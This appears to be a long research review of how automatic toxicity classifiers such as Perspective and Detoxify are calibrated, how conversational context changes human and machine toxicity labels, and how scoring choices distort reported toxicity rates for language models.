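A classifier can process a whole sentence and still produce a score that depends mostly on one word. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports that Detoxify scored "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" at 99.70% for toxicity, but only 0.05% without "stupid". The sentence insults nobody, yet the other words did almost nothing to offset "stupid".

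A common way to find out what a score depends on is to delete or mask a word. If the score drops a lot, the word mattered in that sentence, but the classifier may still be using context. Even a perfect classifier's score should drop when someone deletes "stupid" from "You are stupid." The essay example is informative because its score should have been low from the start. A direct test of context keeps the word and changes what surrounds it, as in "You are smart, not stupid" and "You are stupid, not smart."

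By contrast, Unitary's second example, "Women are not as smart as men", scored 91.41% although it contains no swear word or slur. The classifier had evidently learned more than a list of insults. But without the score for "Women are as smart as men", we cannot tell whether it responded to the meaning of the comparison or to the word "women" appearing near "not" and "smart".

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, looked for such weaknesses in the newer Perspective model. They wrote 250 short examples, most of them offensive without swear words, and rated the toxicity of each themselves. Perspective gave "No one should live without water, electricity and schooling. Except for poor people" a toxicity score of only 10.8%. A classifier has to combine the two sentences to detect the insult, because the first is kind and the second reverses it. Perspective gave the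 friendly sentence "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" a score of 67.2%.

Human raters marked 181 of the 250 examples as toxic. Perspective flagged 34 examples, but with a precision of 0.26, only about nine of those were toxic, so it found about 5% of the toxic examples. Piedras and colleagues chose examples to make Perspective fail and tested many on it before including them, so these figures do not estimate its performance on ordinary text. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech dataset, Perspective came much closer to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model they used for comparison, with an F1 score of 0.48 out of 1 against GPT-3's 0.52.

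The results for swearing are easier to interpret. Perspective called all 18 harmless sentences with swear words in the set toxic. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, called 15 (83%) of them toxic. Nobody had selected the sentences to fool GPT-3, so its result suggests that a large general-purpose model can also react to swearing more than to intent. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current judges may not make the same mistake as often. The 2025 results from Protasov and colleagues show good overall agreement with human raters, but they do not isolate the effect of particular words.

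Functional tests check one ability at a time. HateCheck, a set of 29 such tests for hate-speech detectors, includes harmless sentences that share vocabulary with hateful ones, such as statements that reject hate or quote it to criticize it. Hartmann and colleagues cite HateCheck's developers among the researchers who found that Perspective flags reclaimed slurs too often, and they cite separate work in which Perspective labelled replies opposing hate speech as hateful. A classifier that gave each word a fixed weight would make the same errors. Because HateCheck's tests concern hate speech, they count a rude sentence that attacks no group as harmless, but a toxicity classifier may be right to flag it.

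Words that name social groups can raise a toxicity score, as swear words do. Unitary reports that in 2017 Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a score of 87% and "I am a woman who is deaf" 77%. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training data, in which most comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. Even if every label is correct, a network trained on such data can reduce its errors by treating the word "gay" as evidence of toxicity.

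Lees and colleagues later tested the Charformer on about 2 million sentences built from templates in 12 languages. One of their measures was how often toxic sentences that do not mention a group scored higher than harmless sentences that do. Most results were above 0.7, but for the Korean and Japanese words for a gay person they were 0.5 or lower. At that level, a harmless sentence with the word is at least as likely to get the higher score as a toxic sentence without it, so a single word still affected the score even though the model read the whole sentence.

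The Charformer also did poorly on toxicity without obvious words. Even after Lees and colleagues trained it further to recognize covert toxicity, such as remarks that demean a group indirectly, its AUC was only 0.607. A large multilingual model from Google scored the same. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so neither model had learned much about telling these comments from harmless ones. The drop from 0.977 fits the other evidence that these classifiers rely heavily on strong words and use the rest of the sentence less, though the datasets differ too much to attribute the whole drop to missing keywords.

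### What a score of 0.7 means

Gehman et al. and Hartmann et al. disagree over whether Perspective scores can be read as probabilities, and the answer depends on how Jigsaw calibrated them. Jigsaw used isotonic regression, which sorts labelled texts by the classifier's raw score and fits a curve that never decreases. The curve gives the share of texts that are toxic at each score level, but only for the collection used to fit it, half of which was toxic.

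In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) offer a likely reason for the calibration. As they understood it, Jigsaw mainly wanted 0.8 to remain a useful threshold for moderators whenever it updated the model. That requires scores to stay stable between versions, but not to match how often toxicity occurs in any real collection of text.

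A toxicity score can also be read as the share of readers who would find a text toxic, rather than the chance that the text is toxic. In a GitHub question about Detoxify's scores, a user quotes Perspective's documentation as explaining that 0.8 means 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. The two readings can require different scores. If 60% of readers find each comment in a collection toxic, the correct score for each comment is 0.6 as a share of readers. As the chance of a toxic label it is 1, because a majority vote would label every comment toxic.

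The share of comments called toxic also depends on who is asked. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

Vidgen and colleagues tested whether Perspective's scores can be read as probabilities, using tweets to candidates in the 2017 British election. They divided the scale into 20 equal bands and drew 50 tweets from each. If the scores were true probabilities, about 500 of the 1,000 tweets would have been toxic. Five trained annotators, using Perspective's definition, each marked between 12 and 103 as toxic. By majority vote, tweets scoring about 0.7 had only a 0.2 probability of being toxic.

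The scores were much better at ranking tweets by toxicity (AUC 0.899) than at estimating the probability that a tweet was toxic. Fitting a new curve to human labels corrected most of the error. On tweets held back from the fit, the average squared difference between the score and the human label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) fell from 0.25, the same as if every tweet had scored 0.5, to 0.06. The five annotators were all university-educated and between 18 and 30, so another group might have marked more tweets as toxic. But even the annotator who marked the most found only about a fifth of the number expected from the scores.

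*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) found that treating Perspective scores as probabilities also greatly overestimated the amount of toxicity on three online platforms. The paper compared two ways of applying a correction from one collection to another. The first assumes that a text with a given score is equally likely to be toxic in both collections. The second assumes that the proportion of toxic texts differs between the collections, but that toxic texts have the same distribution of scores in both, as do harmless texts. The calculation that turned 70% into 11% for a collection with 5% toxic texts uses the second assumption.

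A significant change to Perspective in May 2022 provided a test of the correction methods. The platforms probably did not become much more or less toxic then, so a good correction should give similar estimates before and after the change. The first method did, and *Calibrate-Extrapolate* treats this as one reason to prefer it. Differences in the proportion of toxic texts can therefore explain why a balanced calibration set causes overestimates, but the simple calculation may not give the right size for the error, which can only be found with human labels.

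This evidence supports the objection to treating Perspective scores as real-world probabilities. However, the figures come from human comments, and the correspondence between 0.7 and 0.2 may not hold for a language model's output. Vidgen and colleagues recommend that researchers label a sample of their own texts, spread evenly over the scale, and fit a new curve. In their data, the gains from additional labels were already slowing by 1,000 labels.

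Calibration can also change which of two language models looks more toxic. In an invented example with two prompts, the highest scores among the continuations of each prompt are 0.70 and 0.70 for model A, and 0.95 and 0.35 for model B. Expected maximum toxicity, the average of these scores, is 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B. If, according to human labels, scores of 0.35, 0.70 and 0.95 correspond to probabilities of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.80, the recalibrated averages are 0.20 for A and 0.41 for B. The order of the models reverses, although the individual texts keep the same ranking. At a threshold of 0.5, recalibration also lowers A's toxicity probability from 100% to 0%, while B's stays at 50%.

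## Do people judge toxicity differently when they see the context?

Researchers train and test toxicity classifiers on labels from people who usually read each comment without the conversation around it. If people would give the same labels after reading the conversation, a classifier that ignores it loses little accuracy.

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group read each comment alone, while the other also read the discussion title and the comment it replied to. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labeled toxic only with context and four only without it, so the share labeled toxic rose from 4.4% without context to 6.4% with it. One of the four asked whether a design meant "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" This looks hateful on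 its own, but it was a reply to a comment about a flame drawn above a gay pride emblem.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues report the increase as statistically significant, but the 13 changed labels are only weak evidence that context makes comments seem more toxic. If context were equally likely to move a label either way, at least nine of the 13 would move towards toxic about 13% of the time. A larger comparison also supports an increase. Workers who saw the context called 1.5% of 10,000 comments toxic, while workers who didn't see it called 0.6% of another 10,000 toxic.

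The team also tested whether classifiers do better when given the parent comment, using labels from raters who had seen it. Pasting the parent in front of the comment raised Perspective's AUC from 0.793 to 0.819, but the difference was not statistically significant, and classifiers trained to use the parent showed no consistent gain. These results are only weak evidence that context doesn't help. Each test set had about 2,000 comments, of which only about 30 were toxic, so even a real improvement on the few context-dependent comments would have been hard to detect.

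### Larger studies found changes in the other direction

In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public archive of comments on news sites. The original raters had read each comment alone. Five new raters per comment also read the comment it replied to. The share of raters who called a comment toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When the researchers converted these shares to a toxic or non-toxic label, 94.7% of labels were unchanged. They describe the fall as consistent with the 2020 study, but in that study toxicity ratings rose when raters saw the context.

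Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, re-tallied these ratings, counting a comment as toxic if at least half its raters called it toxic. The original raters labelled 7.2% of the replies toxic, while the raters who saw the parent comment labelled only 1.2% toxic. This drop does not match the 5.3% of changed labels because the two papers' labelling rules differ slightly. Context may not explain the whole drop, because the new raters were recruited separately and selected for high accuracy.

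Xenos and colleagues then proposed a new task, **context sensitivity estimation**. The sensitivity of a comment p is

δ(p) = s_without(p) − s_with(p)

where each s is the share of raters who call the comment toxic, without or with the parent. A positive value means that context makes the comment look milder. "Keep the hell out" is an example if the previous post asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". A negative value means the opposite. The share for "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" rose from 37% to 80% when raters saw that it answered a taunt.

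A model trained to predict δ from the comment alone helped to find more context-sensitive comments. Of the 250 comments it ranked as most sensitive in the rest of the archive, 39.6% were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 chosen at random. Giving the model the parent comment as well did not help. Xenos and colleagues suggest this is because a reply such as "NO!!" already shows that its meaning depends on context.

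*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) reports the best-controlled of the larger experiments. Crowd workers labelled 8,018 tweets as abusive or not after reading the earlier tweets in the thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets alone, under the same guidelines. Workers labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. For example, "I'm fucking hanging up now" sounds aggressive in isolation, but it was a joking reply to someone imagining an angry phone call.

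Swear words explain much of the difference. When people saw tweets without context, their labels were similar to those a profanity list would produce. Menini and colleagues measured the association between the abusive label and the presence of a word from such a list, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match). It was 0.77 when raters saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the thread.

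The same tweets also had older labels from another project, whose raters had not seen the context either and had called 24% of the tweets abusive. Using new raters and instructions therefore changed the share labeled abusive by about six percentage points, even though neither group saw the context. That is not much less than the eight-point change from showing raters the context.

The study also found that when raters saw the context, they labeled 12% of tweets with one earlier tweet in the thread as abusive, but only 6% of those with six or more. Some of this gap was there without the context, when raters labeled 20% and 14% as abusive. The relative drop when raters saw the context was still larger in the long threads (56%, compared with 42%), so thread length probably matters, though less than the first comparison suggests.

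*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) reanalysed these two sets of labels. Context changed the label of 1,070 tweets, and 81% of the changes were from toxic to non-toxic. One of the researchers read all 1,070 and concluded that 55% needed context, 31% had been mislabelled by the raters in one condition or the other, and 14% were unclear either way. That means context was necessary for about 590 tweets, or 7% of the dataset, though this figure is approximate because it rests on one person's judgement.

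The Wikipedia and Twitter results may differ less than they seem to, although *Graphically Speaking* (2025) presents them as contrasting, because only text first labelled toxic can become non-toxic. Context turned 4 of the 11 toxic Wikipedia comments non-toxic, and about 59% of the abusive tweets non-abusive. It turned similar shares of the other texts toxic or abusive: 3.8% of the non-toxic comments and 3.1% of the non-abusive tweets. If the tweets' rates had applied to the 250 Wikipedia comments, about six would have become non-toxic and seven toxic, so the number of toxic comments would still have risen slightly. The starting share of toxic text can therefore determine whether context raises or lowers average toxicity.

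### How a small average can hide large changes

The overall share of texts judged toxic can hide the effect of context, because texts that become toxic offset those that stop being toxic. Changes also look small as a percentage of all texts because most comments are harmless with or without context. In the 2020 experiment, one group called 11 comments toxic and the other called 16 toxic, but only seven comments were the same. The groups disagreed on 13 of the 20 comments that at least one of them called toxic.

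The effect is easier to see in a sample with more hostile text. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, used a list of hate words to select 6,846 Reddit replies, each with the comment it answered (its parent). Workers labelled each reply as hate, counter-hate (opposing someone's hate) or neutral. One group saw the parent and another didn't. Workers labelled "You're a sick person" as hate when they read it alone, and as counter-hate when they saw that it answered a remark about incest pornography. Only 26% of the replies labelled counter-hate with the parent had the same label without it. This figure follows the headings in the paper's table. The paper's text describes the changes in reverse, but its label totals fit only the table's headings.

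The following figures come from each study's published counts and percentages. For Reddit, "toxic" means labelled as hate.

| | Toxic without context | Toxic with context | Changed, of all texts | Changed, of texts toxic in either condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Wikipedia | 4.4% | 6.4% | 5% | 65% |
| Menini and colleagues, Twitter | 18% | 10% | 13% | 64% |
| Yu and colleagues, Reddit | 25% | 28% | 21% | 57% |

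On Reddit, the share of replies labeled as hate changed by only three percentage points, although about a fifth of all replies switched between hate and not hate. The last column is high in all three studies, but it overstates the effect of context, because the reanalysis of the tweets showed that some of those changes come from disagreement between raters.

Study design also keeps the average effect of context small. A random sample contains few hostile exchanges, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed raters only the discussion title and one earlier comment. They had tried longer threads, but raters tended to ignore the context. The team therefore shortened it and asked raters whether the earlier comment was more or less toxic than the reply.

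Short replies depend most on context. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 replies that say only "Yes", and ten of them answer a question such as "Are those people vermin?" Raters who see only the replies will call all 1,000 harmless. Showing them the questions raises the toxic share by only one percentage point, even though it corrects their judgment of all ten toxic replies.

### Labels from the targeted groups

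In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) also considered whose judgement counts. They selected 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people, and had GPT-4o write two Reddit-style conversations around each, one hostile and one benign. After a quality check, 4,302 versions with context remained. Six Americans, three of them members of the group in question, rated each item from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

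Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of items, with non-members more often calling them toxic. Context changed labels mainly from benign to toxic for statements about Muslims, women and Black people, and mainly from toxic to benign for the other five groups. The overall toxic share was 40.0% both with and without context. Some cancellation is expected because the study paired each statement with one hostile and one benign conversation, so the equal shares provide little evidence about natural conversations.

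The researchers tested classifiers against the group members' labels. The table shows percent accuracy on the whole test set, which includes items with and without context, and on just the items with context.

| | Whole test set | Items with context |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6 | 57.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2 | 65.2 |
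| o4-mini | 69.7 | 65.2 |
| LlamaCitizen 8B | 75.2 | 74.5 |

All of the models did worse with context. If the test set has the same mix as the full dataset, GPT-4o was right on about 74% of the statements alone and Perspective on about 61%, so GPT-4o, the general-purpose model, lost more accuracy when context was added. Perspective's accuracy had less room to fall, because with 40% of items toxic, a program that always answered "not toxic" would be right about 60% of the time.

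The comparison is not entirely fair to the two moderation services, because Suvarna and colleagues gave them the context, the statement and a follow-up reply as one text. A hostile conversation could therefore raise the score of a harmless statement. The language models received the parts separately, with an instruction to judge the statement. LlamaCitizen, which the team trained on its own data, lost less than a point, suggesting that suitable training examples help.

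### When context improves a classifier

Unlike the 2020 experiment, later studies found benefits from adding context, mostly in data with more context-dependent cases. When Xenos and colleagues put the parent comment in front of each comment, Perspective's average error did not visibly change over the whole dataset, but it fell on comments whose toxicity score had moved by at least 0.2 when raters saw the parent.

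Anuchitanukul and colleagues found a similar pattern on Reddit. Their best context-aware model raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.53 on a full dataset, but from 0.56 to 0.68 on the toxic comments that annotators marked as needing context. Yu and colleagues and *Context Matters* (2025), a study of replies on Twitter, also report better detection when the classifier's input includes the parent post. The 2020 result is therefore most likely due to comments that need context being too rare for the models to learn from or to affect the test score.

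A model given the parent comment may not use it as people do. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic news comments that did not contain "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. Deeper replies address someone more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising as a discussion went on, a rise that human labels do not show. Giving Haiku the parent comment, which could have made clear that "you" was the person being answered, increased the excess rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level.

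### From online comments to model output

A language model's continuation depends on its prompt more directly than most comments depend on the comments they reply to. A RealToxicityPrompts continuation finishes a sentence that someone else began, so a rater who doesn't see the prompt may not know who or what the text is about. Showing raters the prompt would therefore probably change more of their verdicts than showing them the parent comment would in a random sample of comments.

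Whether context makes text seem more or less toxic is harder to predict. Many tweets looked milder in context because the thread showed that people were joking, but half a sentence from a web page rarely provides that kind of information. A chatbot's reply could look worse in context if it agrees with an insult, or better if the user asked for an example of an insult.

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied this kind of agreement by having DialoGPT and GPT-3 reply to 2,000 Reddit threads. Crowd workers then judged the replies in the context of the thread. Most of the offensive replies were offensive on their own, but some were offensive because they endorsed an earlier comment. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Only about six of DialoGPT's 179 offensive replies (3.35%) contained any of 378 listed offensive terms,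 so a word-level check would have missed nearly all of them.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, collected replies that look safe alone but become unsafe in context, such as "I think so" in answer to a racist claim. Most came from Reddit and some from chatbots. Workers first rated each reply alone, and only those judged safe were then rated in context. Perspective did poorly on this set, missing many of the unsafe replies. The set shows that such replies exist, but because it was filtered this way, it cannot show how common they are in ordinary output.

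The statements in *ModelCitizens* are also machine-written, and people rated them with and without context. But GPT-4o wrote the conversations to fit existing statements, whereas a model under test writes its text in response to a prompt. Current assistants are trained to decline or disagree, so they may also endorse insults much less often than DialoGPT and GPT-3 did. The 5% and 13% from the comment studies are therefore poor estimates for model output. Researchers who need an estimate for a particular model have to have people label that model's continuations with and without context.

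### Labels collected without context

Labels from people who never saw the context cannot validate a classifier that uses it. If raters see only the reply, "I think so" gets the same label after a racist claim as after a remark about the weather. A context-aware classifier that flags only the first reply will therefore be marked wrong on one of the two. The classifier that best predicts how people judge the reply alone will score highest.

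The Twitter data show how large this penalty can be. A classifier that reproduced every label from the raters who saw the thread would flag 800 tweets, about 600 of which are among the 1,472 that raters called abusive without context. Tested on the labels collected without context, it would have a precision of about 75%, a recall of 41%, and an F1 of about 0.53, compared with an F1 of 1 for a classifier that reproduced the labels from raters who saw only the tweet.

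Classifiers are trained, as well as tested, on labels given without context. The people who labelled Perspective's training comments did not see the conversation, and neither did the original Civil Comments raters, whose labels trained one of Detoxify's models. Anuchitanukul and colleagues ran Perspective on tweets whose label changed when raters saw the context. It flagged 97% of those that raters considered harmless in context. Raters who saw only the tweet had usually called these toxic too.

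Labels collected with context can also be wrong. Raters may skip the context, or let a hostile parent comment affect how they judge a polite reply. Yu and colleagues showed the parent comment first and made raters wait a few seconds before the reply appeared. For model output, a sound test would randomly assign raters from one pool to read each continuation with or without its prompt. A second group would repeat one of the conditions to show how many labels change when the context stays the same.

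## How much does the classifier's input change the reported toxicity rate?

Automatic toxicity rates, like human judgments, depend on which part of the text is scored. The size of the effect is hard to establish because few researchers have scored the same generated text twice and changed only which part the classifier receives. Most published comparisons also change the generated text, the classifier or the metric.

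Gehman and colleagues made one direct comparison when they built RealToxicityPrompts, scoring each sentence whole and in halves. They chose equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, so half of the whole sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only 22% of the first halves did. The first halves averaged 0.29 and the second halves 0.38, for a combined average of about 0.34. The whole sentences must have averaged at least 0.375, even if every sentence scored at the bottom of its quarter. If the scores were spread evenly within each quarter, the average would be about 0.5.

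The same words scored lower on average after the sentences were split, because the harmless half of a toxic sentence lowers the average. The drop would be much smaller in a random sample of web text, where most sentences are harmless in both halves. Gehman and colleagues also chose many sentences for their high scores, probably including some that the classifier had overrated.

### Cut-off words and longer samples

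Cutting a text off at 20 tokens can also add toxicity by turning an innocent word into a swear word. To avoid this, Welbl and colleagues let their models write up to 100 tokens, deleted any unfinished sentence at the end, and repeated the standard evaluation with 25 continuations per prompt.

The table gives toxicity probability at a threshold of 0.5. The standard model was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. The other three were trained on versions of C4 that excluded documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.

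| | Toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, up to 100 | Non-toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Welbl and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar overall. The four models keep the same order in both, but the gaps between them differ a lot. On non-toxic prompts, the strictest filter appears to cut toxicity probability by 61% in the 20-token samples and by 89% in the longer samples.

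Most of the rates were lower for complete sentences than for 20-token samples, even though a longer text has more room for an insult. This may be because complete sentences contain no cut-off words, and because a doubtful phrase can score lower once the rest of the sentence explains it. Among the exceptions, the standard model's rate on toxic prompts rose from 0.76 to 0.80 with PPLM, a method that adjusts a model's internal state during generation to steer it away from text that a small toxicity classifier would flag. The longer samples differ from the short ones in both length and ending, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Trimming the 20-token samples to the last complete word and rescoring them would show how much the cut-off words contribute.

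The evidence that automatic scores agree better with people on longer samples is also limited. Welbl and colleagues grouped the standard model's continuations by length (under 50 words, 50 to 69, and 70 to 89) and correlated Perspective's scores with human ratings in each group. The correlation was low for short continuations of toxic prompts but similar at every length for non-toxic prompts. Raters judged 300 continuations per model, a quarter of them from toxic prompts, so the result for toxic prompts is based on about 75 texts split among three groups.

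Perspective agreed poorly with the raters on short continuations of toxic prompts, but length may not be the cause. The raters saw the prompt, while Perspective scored only the continuation, and that difference should matter most in these cases.

### Long texts and the 501-character limit

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) used Perspective to score ten documents, each between about 2,000 and 10,000 characters long. The researchers scored each document whole, in 2,000-character chunks and in 5,000-character chunks, averaging the chunk scores. One document of 9,917 characters scored 0.085 whole, 0.205 in 2,000-character chunks and 0.243 in 5,000-character chunks. It had the fifth-lowest score of the ten when scored whole and the eighth-lowest when scored in 5,000-character chunks.

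Perspective's 501-character limit could explain this. In *Hacker's Paradise*, Talas and Hutchings (2023) describe finding the limit while testing the service on song lyrics from a hacking forum. Perspective still accepted requests of up to 20 kB, or roughly 20,000 characters of English. Talas and Hutchings reported the limit to Google as a bug and pointed out that users could get toxic text past automatic moderation by putting harmless text in front of it.

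If the limit applied to the ten documents, the score of 0.085 describes only the first 5% of the long one. Splitting that document in two would give Perspective a second passage of 501 characters, from the middle. For the average to reach 0.243, that passage must have scored about 0.40, which is quite possible. The same calculation gives possible scores for the other nine documents, so the limit could account for all the differences. The differences could also occur if the classifier processes all the text but gives a toxic passage less weight when more text surrounds it.

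The unit of text also changes how toxic a whole collection appears. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* counted 2.5% of the documents in its training data as toxic at a threshold of 0.5, but 4.1% of the 2,000-token samples made from such documents. These percentages are not strictly comparable because a long document supplies several samples.

The limit hardly affects RealToxicityPrompts continuations, but it matters more for chatbots, which often write several hundred words. Suppose a reply of 1,670 characters (about 300 words) contains one short insult that is equally likely to appear anywhere. Perspective would process the insult only about 30% of the time, so most such replies would not count toward the measured toxicity rate. If reply lengths differ between social groups, the limit could also distort a comparison of those groups. A researcher can check any classifier for a hidden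 limit by adding an obvious insult to the end of a long harmless text and seeing whether the score changes.

### Scoring the prompt with the continuation

Welbl and colleagues had raters judge what the continuation added to the prompt, and illustrated this rule with the three examples below. The last column gives their verdicts, and the two columns before it give what a careful reader would conclude from the other inputs.

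| Prompt | Continuation | Continuation alone | Joined text | Continuation in light of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberwakans are poor and stupid. | They have many excellent folk songs. | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Poor people don't deserve to live | in nice houses. | Not toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| Poor people don't deserve to live | in squalor. | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |

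If the classifier scores the prompt and continuation together, it counts the first prompt's toxicity against the model, even though the model changed the subject to something pleasant. But a classifier that sees only the continuation misses the insult that the model completed in the second example.

Joining the prompt and continuation before scoring would have a large effect on RealToxicityPrompts, where about 22% of the prompts score 0.5 or more by themselves. A harmless continuation would dilute the score and bring some of the joined texts below the threshold, but the result would still depend heavily on the prompts. If none fell below it, a model that wrote only harmless text would still have a toxic fraction of at least 22%. On the toxic prompts alone, every model would then score close to 100%, so the scores could not be used to distinguish good models from bad ones.

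A classifier that doesn't see the prompt misses agreement with toxic statements, such as "I think so" in reply to a racist claim. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, tested detoxification methods on three open models by classifying the generated text both with and without the prompt.

The models generated 25 replies, each 5 to 30 tokens long, to each of 526 questions from FFT, a safety dataset. One classifier scored the replies alone, and Llama Guard evaluated each reply together with its question.

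Of the four methods, Goodtriever looks up toxic and non-toxic passages and uses them to adjust the probability of each next token. Self-debiasing makes a token less likely if its probability rises when a description of toxic text precedes the prompt. SDVTR finds a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to toxicity and steers away from it. FGDILP, which Yi and colleagues propose, combines several such directions for different kinds of toxicity. The table gives percentages.

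| | Llama-2-chat, alone | Llama-2-chat, with question | Vicuna, alone | Vicuna, with question | Llama 2, alone | Llama 2, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 32.1 | 27.6 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 71.2 | 58.4 |
| Goodtriever | 22.8 | 29.9 | 11.0 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 54.2 |
| Self-debiasing | 24.9 | 29.8 | 30.8 | 28.8 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| SDVTR | 20.2 | 32.4 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 43.3 | 53.8 |
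| FGDILP | 10.0 | 28.8 | 4.1 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 52.9 |

For Llama-2-chat, all four methods lowered measured toxicity when the classifier scored replies alone, but slightly raised it when the classifier scored replies together with their questions. For Vicuna, Goodtriever seemed to remove most of the toxicity on the first measure and none on the second. FGDILP did better, but its reduction shrank from 92% on the first measure to 33% on the second. Self-debiasing on Vicuna was the main exception, with reductions of about 40% on both measures, but Yi and colleagues call the resulting loss of fluency unacceptable.

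These methods may remove rude words and leave the agreement in place, but the table can't establish this, because the scorer changed along with the input. For replies scored alone, the paper names Perspective as the scorer in one passage and a classifier based on Microsoft's DeBERTa model in another. Llama Guard, which classified the pairs, applies a safety policy that covers more than rudeness.

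The summaries differ too. The figure for pairs is the share of all pairs that Llama Guard flagged, while the figure for replies alone appears to be the share of questions with at least one toxic reply. Yi and colleagues define the latter as an average proportion over the 25 texts, but their results suggest otherwise. On non-toxic RealToxicityPrompts, they report 38.9% for GPT-2-Large. This is near the 48% of prompts for which Gehman and colleagues found at least one toxic continuation from the smaller GPT-2, and far above the 4.2% of continuations that were toxic in the later replication. Running Llama Guard on the same replies with and without the questions, and summarizing both runs the same way, would isolate the effect of the input.

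Yi and colleagues also asked three students to compare replies from Llama-2-chat, and the students usually found FGDILP and Goodtriever about equally toxic. This seems to fit the figures with the question (28.8% and 29.9%) better than the figures without it (10.0% and 22.8%). But ties are weak evidence, because if most replies are harmless under both methods, most comparisons end in a tie even when one method produces twice as many toxic replies. Yi and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard reacted partly to the style of the replies, which could explain why its figures for Llama-2-chat went up.

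### Moving the threshold

How much a small change in score affects the toxicity rate depends on the threshold, which is not part of the input. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers choose thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc and often don't report them.

Most ordinary text scores low, so the number of texts counted as toxic grows quickly as the threshold falls. In Welbl and colleagues' figures for C4, about 0.6% of documents score 0.5 or more, 15% score above 0.2, 43% above 0.1 and 78% above 0.05. Lowering the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.4 nearly doubled the rate in the training data for *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, from 4.1% of samples to 8.1%.

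These are web documents, and a model's continuations will have a different distribution, but the same principle applies. Adding a few words of context that raise each score by 0.1 will greatly increase the toxicity rate if many continuations score between 0.4 and 0.5, but will barely change it if almost none do.

### How 25 samples magnify small errors

One false positive among 25 continuations is enough to count a prompt towards toxicity probability. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, and the classifier wrongly flags each continuation with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes one continuation correctly is 1 − p. The chance that it passes all 25 is (1 − p)²⁵, and the chance of at least one false positive is

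1 − (1 − p)²⁵

With p = 0.01, this is 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 0.22. Even if a classifier correctly labels 99% of harmless continuations, this harmless model would appear to produce toxic text for 22% of prompts. The table gives the result for other error rates and numbers of samples.

| False positives per continuation | 5 samples | 10 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 11.8% |
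| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 22.2% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 39.7% |
| 4% | 18.5% | 33.5% | 64.0% |

If the classifier's input slightly raises its error rate, the model can look much more toxic. For example, if cut-off words raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, the toxic fraction rises by one percentage point, but the toxicity probability rises by about 17 percentage points.

The weak assumption here is that the classifier's errors are independent. Continuations of the same prompt tend to share a topic, and a prompt that names a social group may raise all 25 scores. Suppose the average error rate is still 1%, but all the errors fall on a tenth of the prompts, where the classifier wrongly flags one continuation in ten. About 93% of those prompts would have at least one false positive, which is 9.3% of all prompts instead of 22%. If the errors instead affected every continuation of 1% of the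 prompts, only 1% of prompts would have a false positive. For a given average error rate, the formula gives the largest possible effect.

The same arithmetic applies to correct flags. If flags were independent across continuations, the 4.2% of GPT-2 continuations flagged in the replication would imply a toxicity probability of 66%, well above the 48% that Gehman and colleagues measured. Some clustering would explain the difference, although the two studies are not directly comparable.

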